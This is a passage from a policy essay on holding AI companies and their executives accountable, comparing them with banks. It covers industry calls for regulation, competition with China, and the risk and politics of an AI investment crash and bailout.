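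In September, Amodei went further and proposed that outside evaluators work inside each developer with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed putting such limits into law. He still opposed a pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

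Some observers take these appeals at face value. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note that businesses normally fight limits on competition and conclude, "Maybe we should believe them." Willies (2026), in *AI Companies Want Government to Save Their Business Model—Not Humanity*, suspects that high costs and weak profits are the real reason for the appeals. David Sacks, who called the November plan "regulatory capture", argued that large developers could absorb the fixed costs of complying but companies with many small models could not.

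In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he writes but is also self-serving, because every proposal would benefit Anthropic and Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf also rejects the comparison between Amodei's evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who depends on Anthropic's permission, and earns a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earn, will eventually apply for a job there.

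In his November essay, Amodei answers part of this criticism by proposing to make evaluators compulsory. He also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That position could cost Anthropic money in court, and its decision to delay training its next model by six weeks could also be costly. Accepting such costs is better evidence of sincerity than writing an essay. Mowshowitz, who supports Amodei on liability, still considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Legislators need to judge the proposals separately from the motives, because an executive's sincerity doesn't determine whether the rules he proposes are good.

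Insiders' support probably makes regulation more likely, because insiders know what to regulate and make it harder for the industry to claim that critics do not understand the technology. But by early December Congress had passed no such law, and the companies had only signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Insiders' support is less helpful for personal accountability. An executive who had asked for limits could blame Congress for a later disaster, and attention to future laws may distract from existing ones. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable.

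### Local vetoes and competition with China

Bank customers could move their money, but they had no vote on whether banks could sell mortgage securities. People who live near a proposed data centre can often stop it, and by April 2026 legislators in at least 12 states had proposed restrictions or bans, according to *Tech bros beware* (2026). This gives critics of AI more control over the industry than critics of banks had, but it does not help them punish anyone.

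Competition with China could protect AI companies as the fear of collapse protected banks. Officials who believe that a Chinese lead would endanger the country have a reason to avoid burdening American developers. This protection could also last longer, since a financial panic usually ends within months, while the rivalry with China may continue for decades. But officials can also restrict companies on national security grounds, as the Commerce Department did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Amodei and Mowshowitz both argue that the United States can slow China in other ways, such as by limiting its access to advanced chips, and so has room for some caution at home.

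Rakoff's distinction between charging a bank and charging its chief executive also applies to AI companies. Putting one AI executive on trial seems unlikely to make the United States fall behind China.

### If the AI boom ends in a crash

A market crash followed by a rescue would make the two cases much more alike, because the losses would be real and the companies would owe something to taxpayers. The possibility of a rescue came up in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, under which the government would cover some losses if borrowers could not repay. After an angry reaction, she wrote that people had taken her words out of context. Altman then said, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centres," according to The National's *Have AI and Big Tech executives jumped the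 shark?* (2025).

Anger got a quick result here, but OpenAI only had to drop an idea. Weeks later Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can’t afford to go backwards". The Open Markets Institute sees the two remarks as the quiet start of a campaign for a bailout. That may be too suspicious. Sacks had also said that month that there would be no federal bailout, because other developers would replace one that failed.

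Fears of a crash come from the gap between spending and income. In *After the AI Crash*, a plan from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan forecast of $5 trillion in AI infrastructure investment over five years. The bank's analysts thought the industry would need $650 billion in yearly revenue to justify that investment, but OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $17 billion in 2025. Revenue has grown quickly since. Ramzanali wrote in March that Anthropic expected no profit before 2029, but Karpf notes that the company had reported two profitable quarters by September.

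Ramzanali describes two possible crashes. In one, the damage stays mostly within the technology industry, as it did after 2000, when the Nasdaq lost about 80 percent of its value. In the other, it spreads through the economy, as in 2008. Circular financing could spread the damage. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, but if the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. Private credit could also spread the damage, because the money these funds lend often comes from pensions and life insurance.

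The Vanderbilt and Open Markets plans both oppose a rescue, for partly different reasons. Ramzanali takes the danger of a wider crash seriously and wants Congress to prepare reforms now, because it tends to shelve the more ambitious ones when rushed. He proposes limits on circular financing, more help for unemployed workers, a public computing service built from abandoned data centres, and a law separating the ownership of data centres from the ownership of AI models. He also wants the government to prosecute fraud, which it avoided doing in recent crises. If companies get relief, he thinks the public should get something in return, such as shares.

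The Open Markets plan, by Matthew Scherer, argues that no rescue of AI companies would be needed, because they are neither vital to the economy nor likely to spread losses as banks do. A bank can fail in a day if depositors all demand their money, and its failure can stop other people's payments. If an AI developer failed, its customers could move to a competitor and someone could buy its computers. Scherer also warns about covert bailouts, such as relief from taxes or legal obligations. These would be harder to oppose than a $700 billion fund, because fewer people would notice them.

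The market falls of autumn 2026 did not seriously test these claims. By October, investors were moving money to protect themselves, according to Jacobin's *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026). On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip companies lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. No AI developer needed a rescue, and two weeks after the November fall investors bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares.

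Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’* (2026) reported that, as shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell, watchdog groups wanted legislators to rule out a bailout. Three days later the California Democrat Adam Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, wrote that taxpayers should not rescue the industry or its investors. Legislators can easily promise this before a crisis, but they may not keep to it during one. In 2008 the House rejected TARP, then passed it within days.

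The part of Schiff's promise that covers investors may be harder to keep. Common Dreams' *The Price of Deregulation* (2026) argues that Washington is weakening its oversight of banks while they take on some of the AI companies' risk. If those banks or large insurers were about to fail, a government could refuse to help AI companies but still rescue their lenders. The AI companies would benefit indirectly if the rescue allowed their lenders to give them more time to repay.

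The form of a rescue would also affect what happened to executives. President Trump has shown interest in taking government stakes in AI companies. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, opposes this because it would concentrate power in Washington. Ramzanali's idea of public shares in return for relief has a similar drawback. A government that owned part of OpenAI would bear part of any fine, as it did when AIG had to repay the cost of its bonuses, and might hesitate to investigate the company's managers.

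A failure without a rescue would remove that conflict of interest, but Iceland and Lehman Brothers show that prosecutions may or may not follow. Any charges after an AI crash would probably concern misleading accounts or false statements to investors, because financial collapses tend to expose those offences. An executive might then go to prison for deceiving shareholders, but still no one would have been held accountable for the jobs lost to AI or the dangers people feared from it.
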